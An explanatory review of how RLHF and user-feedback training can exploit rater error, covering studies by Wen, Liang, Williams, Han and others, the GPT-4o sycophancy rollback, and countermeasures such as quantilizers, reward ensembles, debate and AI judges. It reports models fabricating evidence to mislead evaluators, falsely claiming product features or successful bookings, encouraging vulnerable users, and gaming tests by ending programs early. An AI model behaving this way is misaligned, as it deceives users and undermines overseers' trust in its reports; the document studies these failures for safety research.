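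Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known correct answers. Besides their programming task, they used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. A language model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Several people without a time limit had already determined the correct answer.

The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged programs from APPS, a collection of programming problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

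The reading task had two versions. In one, the reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments (the task-specific reward). In the other, it learned from Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward).

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
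| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests for it. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

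The model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument for one answer could end up supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of "statement and statistics" that the model had fabricated.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's, but the evaluator's tests immediately exposed faults in the earlier model's program and found none in the trained model's. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests much like the evaluators'. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

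### Bugs in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was too unrealistic to support the paper's conclusion. They had planned to build on the work, but when they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to problems in the code:

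- Neither reward model for the reading task saw the story. They could reward a persuasive argument but had no means of checking it.
- The code cut the stories given to the language model to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question.
- In the programming task, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

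In the reading task, then, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one. The learned reward was almost unrelated to correctness, but arguments still differed in how persuasive they sounded, so training made them more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran a corrected version of the reading task that used the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. As the learned reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%.

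They attribute the whole of the original result to the missing information, but one of their own tests suggests that it may not be the only cause. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full stories explain the large gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

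They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model that gets 72% of questions right could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. Nobody has rerun the training on the task-specific reward with the bugs fixed, although its reward model wasn't given the story either.

The programming result is also untested, but the bugs affect it less. About two thirds of the problem descriptions reached the model intact, and the reward came from running its programs on real tests. The reward's main weakness was that it checked only easy cases, and the evaluators had the same weakness.

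In reply, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the full text either. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents. Chandna and colleagues objected that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentioned these restrictions.

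The reply justifies withholding text from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the language model. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so human raters also judge arguments without knowing the whole source. But a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide the necessary text from the language model. In the reading task, the experiment shows that training can make a model more misleading when it has little chance of becoming more accurate. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF puts a model in that position.

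### A chatbot that sells

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated online shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had the specifications of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers then used RLHF to train the chatbot on how satisfied customers were at the end of the conversation, before they found out whether the product suited them.

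A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of human customers in training. It made the purchase and compared the chatbot's answers. The training therefore shows what happens when a chatbot optimises for the approval of an AI rater that can't see the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what these chatbots told customers about the cheapest product. The table shows how often one of them, based on Llama-3-8b, said the product had the feature the customer wanted.

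| Specification given to the chatbot | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Over the same training, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The researchers also gave the chatbot multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each option. These probabilities shifted less than its statements to customers, so the statements had not changed simply because the model had lost information about the facts. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

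The researchers also looked for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. They scored each outcome at −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before training and 0.89 afterwards. These figures are less certain than the counts of false claims, because an AI judge labelled the paltering and other misleading tactics. People doing similar labelling agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, although the judge matched their majority 70% to 90% of the time.

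Liang and colleagues tested the shop with 200 human participants. One group used the RLHF chatbot, and the other used a chatbot trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing the outcome of the purchase.

| | RLHF chatbot | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
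| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were about the same for a chatbot that helped them and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer comparing the two on immediate feedback would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. However, the purchases were imaginary and no group used the untrained chatbot, so the study can't show how much RLHF raised human approval.

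### When raters choose the better answer

In the shop, customers approved of advice they would have rejected if they had known the facts. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how an unwanted trait can spread even if raters correctly choose the better answer every time. Developers usually have raters compare answers written by the model they are training. If that model's best answers also tend to promote a certain brand, raters who pick the best answer will usually pick the promotion too. The data don't record why raters chose an answer, so a reward model may learn to reward the promotion itself.

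In one experiment, researchers trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without the word higher 79% of the time. Yet a reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with the word higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. People who ranked the answers produced similarly skewed data.

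The reward model scores answers higher for containing the word "AI". This is a model error, but the word can become more common without it. Four independent reward models scored answers slightly lower for containing "AI", other things being equal. Best-of-n sampling with these models still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. The covariance rule for traits predicts this. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, it stopped becoming more common.

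Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the trait on purpose, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Even when answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing it from 11% to 33%.

### Annotators and users

Paid annotators usually compare answers to someone else's question and follow written guidelines. Users rate answers to their own questions, often with a single click, and they may care a great deal about being right.

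Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on user feedback can exploit weaknesses few people have, because a conversation contains clues about the user who will rate it. A model normally has no such information about annotators, so training on their ratings can reinforce only tactics that work on average across them.

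Suppose users describe a harmful plan, and 10% of a model's replies encourage it. One user in 50 rates encouragement a point higher than sound advice, and everyone else rates it a point lower. Annotators with the same mix of tastes would, on average, rate encouragement 0.96 points below sound advice. RLHF's exact solution at β = 4 gives the following shares of encouraging replies.

| | Users who like encouragement | Other users | All users |
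|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Trained on annotators' average rating | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Trained on users' own ratings | 86% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The last row assumes that the model can tell from a user's messages which group the user is in. The reweighting then happens separately for each group, so the small size of one group doesn't matter. The average over all users also improves, from 10% to 1.9%, and a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that training had made the model safer.

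Williams and colleagues found this pattern with simulated users. In one of their settings, users discussed problems such as the temptation to take drugs, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. When only 2% of users rated this way, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. This happened even when the prompts didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

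In another setting, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Users didn't have to be unusual to be misled, since anyone who rated the conversation immediately could believe the claim.

Language models played all of these users, following the researchers' instructions about what to reward. The experiments show what optimisation can do with such feedback, but they don't measure how often real people give it.

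### A trial with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to its messages. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and collected at least a million prompts for each.

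| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that optimising for a human rating raises that rating among real users. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

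The goodbyes are an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

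Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts, though. About 2% more messages contained "bye", and if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would add about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone.

The trial is weaker evidence that users were worse off. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it is another proxy. It may also have fallen because the chatbot was trained on more goals at once. In casual conversation, people may want a warmer tone. However, the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on it did little to encourage accuracy.

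### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

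Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures over its testers' impressions when it decided to release the update.

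By 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

The episode shows that users' approval can support the release of a model that its own developer soon judges to be worse. But it can't show that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI describes its own explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the cause, the company would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without the thumbs signal, as Meta did with hearts. The account also gives no figures for how much approval or sycophancy rose.

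User feedback, one of the signals OpenAI monitored after the release, also helped reveal the problem. Users' comments about a model can expose a fault that doesn't show in their average rating.

### Users who approve of distortion

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, from one week in December 2025, for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Most often, the model validated what the user already believed; it rarely invented facts. For example, it told people who thought they were under surveillance that the evidence confirmed it.

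Users gave potentially disempowering exchanges a thumbs-up more often than the average exchange. People who seek validation may be more generous with their ratings, so this doesn't prove that the validation caused the higher ratings. Either way, a developer who trained on the raw ratings would reward such exchanges.

Asking for ratings later would help only if users discovered the mistake. In the simulated shop, they eventually learned whether the television had 8K resolution. In about one in 2,000 of the Claude conversations, the classifiers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most still expressed the belief and showed no regret, so a later rating from them would probably contain the same error.

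## Countermeasures and what each one leaves uncorrected

Developers can intervene at any step between the rater's judgement and the trained policy. They can limit how strongly training optimises, improve the reward model, subtract a known bias from its scores, help raters judge better, or replace the raters. A remedy can reduce rater error only if it adds information that the original ratings lack.

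### Limiting the pressure

KL penalties and early stopping keep the policy close to its starting point, and Gao and colleagues found they worked about equally well. Neither requires developers to know which answers people overrate, so both limit the harm from rater error as well as model error. But they leave the errors in place and give up some real improvement. Finding the best stopping point also requires a measure of true value.

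Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might describe what a person would ordinarily do. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as a compromise between imitating a human and maximising a score.

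The method comes with a guarantee about harm that the proxy misses. Let π₀(y) be the base probability of answer y, and Q(y) the quantilizer's. Selecting the top fraction q removes the other answers and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(y) is never more than π₀(y)/q. If c(y) is the hidden harm of an answer and is never negative, then

average harm under Q = sum of Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) · sum of π₀(y)c(y)

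A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. This bound holds whatever the source of the harm, so it covers answers that fool every rater.

In Gans's three-answer example, the worst answer, C, had the highest proxy score but made up only 2% of the starting policy's answers. A quantilizer would give these results.

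| Fraction q | Share of C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Best-of-n sampling satisfies the same kind of bound, because it can't make any answer more than n times as common. But a quantilizer achieves higher proxy scores under the same limit. With a limit of 10, its answers average the 95th percentile by proxy score, compared with about the 91st for best-of-n. No method can offer a better guarantee for a given q. If a method made some answer more than 1/q times as common, all the harm might come from that answer, and the bound would fail.

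*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilization's guarantee depends on hidden effects being harmful or neutral. If they can also be enormously good, a quantilizer might discard the ordinary actions that had those benefits, and the only safe option is to imitate the base distribution. If there is a modest limit on how bad hidden effects can be, maximising the score may be better.

The base distribution must also be fairly safe already, because quantilizers protect against rare disasters much better than against common biases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model's starting policy is the obvious candidate. But if it agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, the bound for q = 0.1 is 300%, which rules out nothing.

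Quantilizers also work less well over many decisions. Five choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, which matters if the harm depends on the combination. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. The report also discusses short-sighted training, in which an overseer approves or rejects each step and later outcomes don't affect the reward. The agent then has no incentive to set up a reward many steps ahead, for example by writing easy tests that its own code will later pass. But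 an overseer who misjudges a step would still reward the mistake.

### Fresh labels and ensembles

Developers can repair a reward model during training by collecting ratings of the current policy's answers and retraining on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains in performance. Each round also needs new annotations and another training run. New ratings would have corrected the "pls halp" summaries but not the robot hand, because raters kept approving it.

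A cheaper countermeasure is to train several reward models on the same ratings and see where they disagree. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer scores of 5, 5 and 6, and a strange one 9, 8 and 2. The strange answer has the higher average, but a developer who uses the lowest score, called a pessimistic score, will prefer the ordinary one. Another version subtracts a penalty from the average score that grows with the disagreement.

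Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model in place of people. With best-of-n sampling, pessimistic scoring nearly eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, it also needed a small KL penalty.

Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that policies could still exploit errors that every model in an ensemble shared. Ensembles worked better when the underlying language models came from separate training runs, but some shared errors remained. If raters consistently prefer flattery, accurate reward models will all give it high scores. Their agreement is evidence that they have learned H, but it isn't evidence about V.

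### Choosing which answers to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask in *How to post-train on a surrogate* which answers experts should label when they have time for only a few. Because expert review is expensive, developers often train a policy against an AI judge, which they first correct with a small set of expert labels. If the experts label typical answers from the starting policy, the sample will probably miss the rare ones that the judge badly overrates, and the policy will then learn to produce them during training.

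Let r be the corrected score and h the experts' own. The loss from training on r instead of h, allowing for the KL penalty, is at most

(β/2) · C · Var(r − h)

The variance measures how far the corrected judge still differs from the experts on the kinds of answer they labelled. C is the largest factor by which training could make any answer more common than it was in the labelling sample. The sample should therefore include answers that are rare now but could become common.

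Envelope sampling chooses answers to make the worst possible C as small as it can be. Suppose an answer has probability s after training against the uncorrected judge, and that a plausible correction could raise its score by up to d compared with the others. Its probability could then reach

s / (s + (1 − s) · e^(−βd))

The envelope gives each answer a probability proportional to this maximum. If βd = 4, an answer with s = 50% could reach 98%, and one with s = 1% could reach 36%. The first answer was 50 times as common as the second, but under the envelope it is less than three times as common. In practice, developers can draw answers from a policy trained against the uncorrected judge and keep the rarer ones more often.

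One experiment trained a model to write medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and training then used the revised judge.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
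|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. The labels and quality scores came from a stronger AI model, not from physicians.

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. It gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after optimisation at β = 4 for a judge instructed to reward agreement. Correcting the judge with 256 typical labels left the rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting policy.

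A simpler option is to label answers from the policy trained against the uncorrected judge, without favouring the rare ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that this wasn't enough when the judge overrated different bad answers by different amounts.

The theory treats expert labels as the truth. The method can correct ordinary raters' errors if the experts who supply the labels have more time or knowledge. If the experts share the raters' bias, the method finds the answers on which the judge disagrees with the experts and trains the judge to make the same mistake.

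### Subtracting a known bias

If developers know that raters overvalue a feature, they can lower the score of every answer that has it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. As explained earlier, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by M₁/M₀, the ratio between the averages of e^(βR) for agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ). The odds stay the same when

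λ = (1/β) · log(M₁/M₀)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree with the mistake no more often than the starting policy does. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what training would otherwise teach.

When every agreeing answer scores half a point too high, the penalty is half a point at every β. When only a few agreeing answers score very high, the penalty changes with β. In the earlier example, every correcting answer scored 1, most agreeing answers scored 0 and one agreeing answer in a hundred scored 3. The formula gives no penalty at β = 1, 0.47 at β = 3 and 0.85 at β = 4. A developer who set the penalty during a mild training run would have to set it again for a stronger one.

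The penalty only preserves the starting policy's rate of agreement, so a model that endorsed 30% of users' mistakes before training will still endorse 30%. The penalty also applies only where the user is wrong, so applying it requires detecting both false beliefs and agreement with them. Agreement can be implicit, for instance when an answer includes only the facts that suit the user, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

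Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### When one bias replaces another

Length is easier to measure than agreement, so a length penalty avoids the detection problem. But in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that training may then exploit a different bias. Features such as length and confidence tend to occur together or exclude each other, so when developers stop rewarding one, they also change how often the others appear.

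A language model with 3 billion parameters was trained against a public reward model, with λ points subtracted for every 100 tokens in an answer. There were four training runs for each value of λ. Accuracy is measured on trivia questions the model answered in its own words and on multiple-choice questions. Confidence is the average probability the model gave that its trivia answers were right.

| | Average length (tokens) | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Stated confidence |
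|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 56% | 60% | 81% |
| λ = 0 | 204 | 56% | 61% | 80% |
| λ = 4 | 188 | 52% | 61% | 82% |
| λ = 8 | 170 | 41% | 62% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With the larger penalty, the model became less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty had none of these effects.

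Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift from length to confidence. Expressing doubt adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already score direct answers higher than hedged ones.

The result is a less clear example of removing a bias. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than they were before training. With λ = 4, which returned answers to about their original length, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell, as confidence rose by only 4 points. The experiment shows that a penalty can do harm beyond the feature it targets, but a smaller penalty might have avoided most of that harm.

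A length penalty could also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty would favour them. But in the training experiment, the measures of sycophancy didn't change significantly.

### Why tests on fixed answers miss the problem

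Developers often check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers and confirming that length no longer predicts the score. But the trained policy gives different answers, in which length may relate differently to the other features.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed answers can reliably detect the problem, even one that includes every answer's true value. In their example, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The three features are unrelated in the test set. An answer's true value is its quality alone, but the reward is the sum of all three features. The developer then removes length from the reward.

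If the features are normally distributed, the exact solution to RLHF raises each feature's average by β times the sum of its correlations with all the features in the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence and average quality by −β times their correlations with length in the starting policy's answers. The table shows four possible starting policies, with one sign in the published example reversed so that confidence rises instead of falling.

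| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5β | +0.5β |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5β | −0.1β |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5β |

The correction succeeds in the first row. In the second, it improves the answers but also makes them more confident. In the third, confidence rises and quality falls, which is harmful substitution. In the fourth, longer answers are better, and the correction only removes useful information. All four cases have the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test results are identical.

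There is an exception if the test answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β. The developer can then estimate what training will do by reweighting those answers by e^(βR), though the estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from where it started.

Tests on fixed answers still give some indication of how well a reward model will work in optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with performance in reinforcement learning.

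In a retest on five reward models, a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers in one test. But optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newest models now favoured shorter answers. In three of those four, score was more strongly related to length than before the correction. In a mathematics test, selecting answers with one of the corrected models reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

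To check for substitution, researchers need to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the true value of the resulting answers along with other features such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, none of which had enough reported results to rule out substitution. Even a full check covers only the features someone thought to measure, and it needs a measure of true value that doesn't come from the same biased ratings.

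### Helping raters judge better

Raters make many errors because they can't check an answer in the time they have. One response is to have an AI system point out flaws in the answer. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a language model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critiques of computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the AI's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons. The AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

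Debate gives the rater two assistants that argue for opposite answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges, who answered questions about stories they couldn't see. The debaters could see the stories and quote from them, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that in this task a true claim was easier to defend than a false one.

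Debate helps judges more when the opponent can answer back. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two human experts debate, and 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found no improvement when judges read one written argument for each side, although showing them selected passages from the source text did help. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from access to reliable quotations. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges, debate helped most clearly where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and gave mixed results elsewhere.

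The main objection is that an assistant can share the rater's bias or exploit it. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, a model trained for approval became better at defending wrong answers with invented evidence. Training a critic on the same approval would reward the same behaviour. Debate reduces this risk if the opponent can expose the trick, but not if both debaters have the same blind spot or the judge is swayed by something neither side can rebut, such as a more likeable style. The studies above measured how well people judged but did not train a policy on the improved judgements, and optimisation might still exploit the mistakes that remain.

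Help with checking also does little for preferences that don't depend on the facts, such as a liking for encouragement.

### Ratings after the consequences

Another way to give raters more information is to collect their ratings later. In the simulated shop, people were much less likely to regret their decision if the chatbot had trained on ratings given after the purchase.

Waiting is impractical for advice whose results take years to appear, so training would often have to rely on simulated consequences. A model predicts what will happen if the user follows the advice, and the rater judges the predicted outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this can help even when the AI system being trained makes the prediction. The rater no longer has to guess the consequences from a persuasive conversation. But a mistaken prediction leads to a mistaken rating, and if the policy could influence the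 prediction, training would reward it for making its own advice look good.

Delayed ratings are also subject to memory errors, such as duration neglect. They miss harms that the person never notices, and most of the Claude users who had adopted a distorted belief never noticed it.

### Rewards that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with a program that checks the answer. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that learned to reason by trying problems and receiving a reward for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided using a learned reward model at this stage because the language model might learn to exploit it during large-scale training.

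A correct answer key removes the rater's errors about whether the answer is right, but it doesn't assess anything else. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. Tests of code check only the cases someone wrote down, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed. A model may also interfere with the test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to end programs early in a way that the testing software counted as success.

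Proof checkers are much stricter, because they verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Verification also doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting or whether a person could learn anything from the proof.

### AI judges

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers can write principles or a detailed rubric and ask a language model to apply them. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) did this for harmlessness. A model compared pairs of answers according to written principles, and its choices were used to train the reward model. People still rated the answers for helpfulness.

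AI judges can match human raters closely. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a model without that training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. But because people made these comparisons, an error that they share with AI judges would have counted in favour of both trained models.

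Written principles can correct rater error when people endorse a rule but don't follow it while rating. A rubric can include rules to ignore length or to penalise agreement with a false claim, but the judge model still has to apply them correctly. As Wang and colleagues put it, the policy is then optimising another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

Some of those blind spots are unlike human ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But in a test on pairs of similar answers, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to favour their own writing. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues wrote a single fixed reply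 that ignored the user's request and was designed to confuse the judge. It won 86.5% of comparisons on a popular benchmark. Newer judges have similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the reward model from their length experiment, which found that the model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with a fabricated quotation from a named official. The medical judge that rewarded invented vital signs was also a recent model.

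### How much training still depends on human preferences

In 2026, many developers no longer have a person assign each reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe training against AI judges and other cheap substitutes for human ratings as common practice, and Wang and colleagues treat human feedback, AI feedback and checkable rewards as three established methods. Leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each method contributes.

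Human preferences still matter most where nobody can write a reliable test, as with tone, personal advice and open-ended writing. Lamparth and colleagues call RLHF the primary way to shape such behaviour. DeepSeek also used preference-based reward models to train R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, after training it on mathematics and code.

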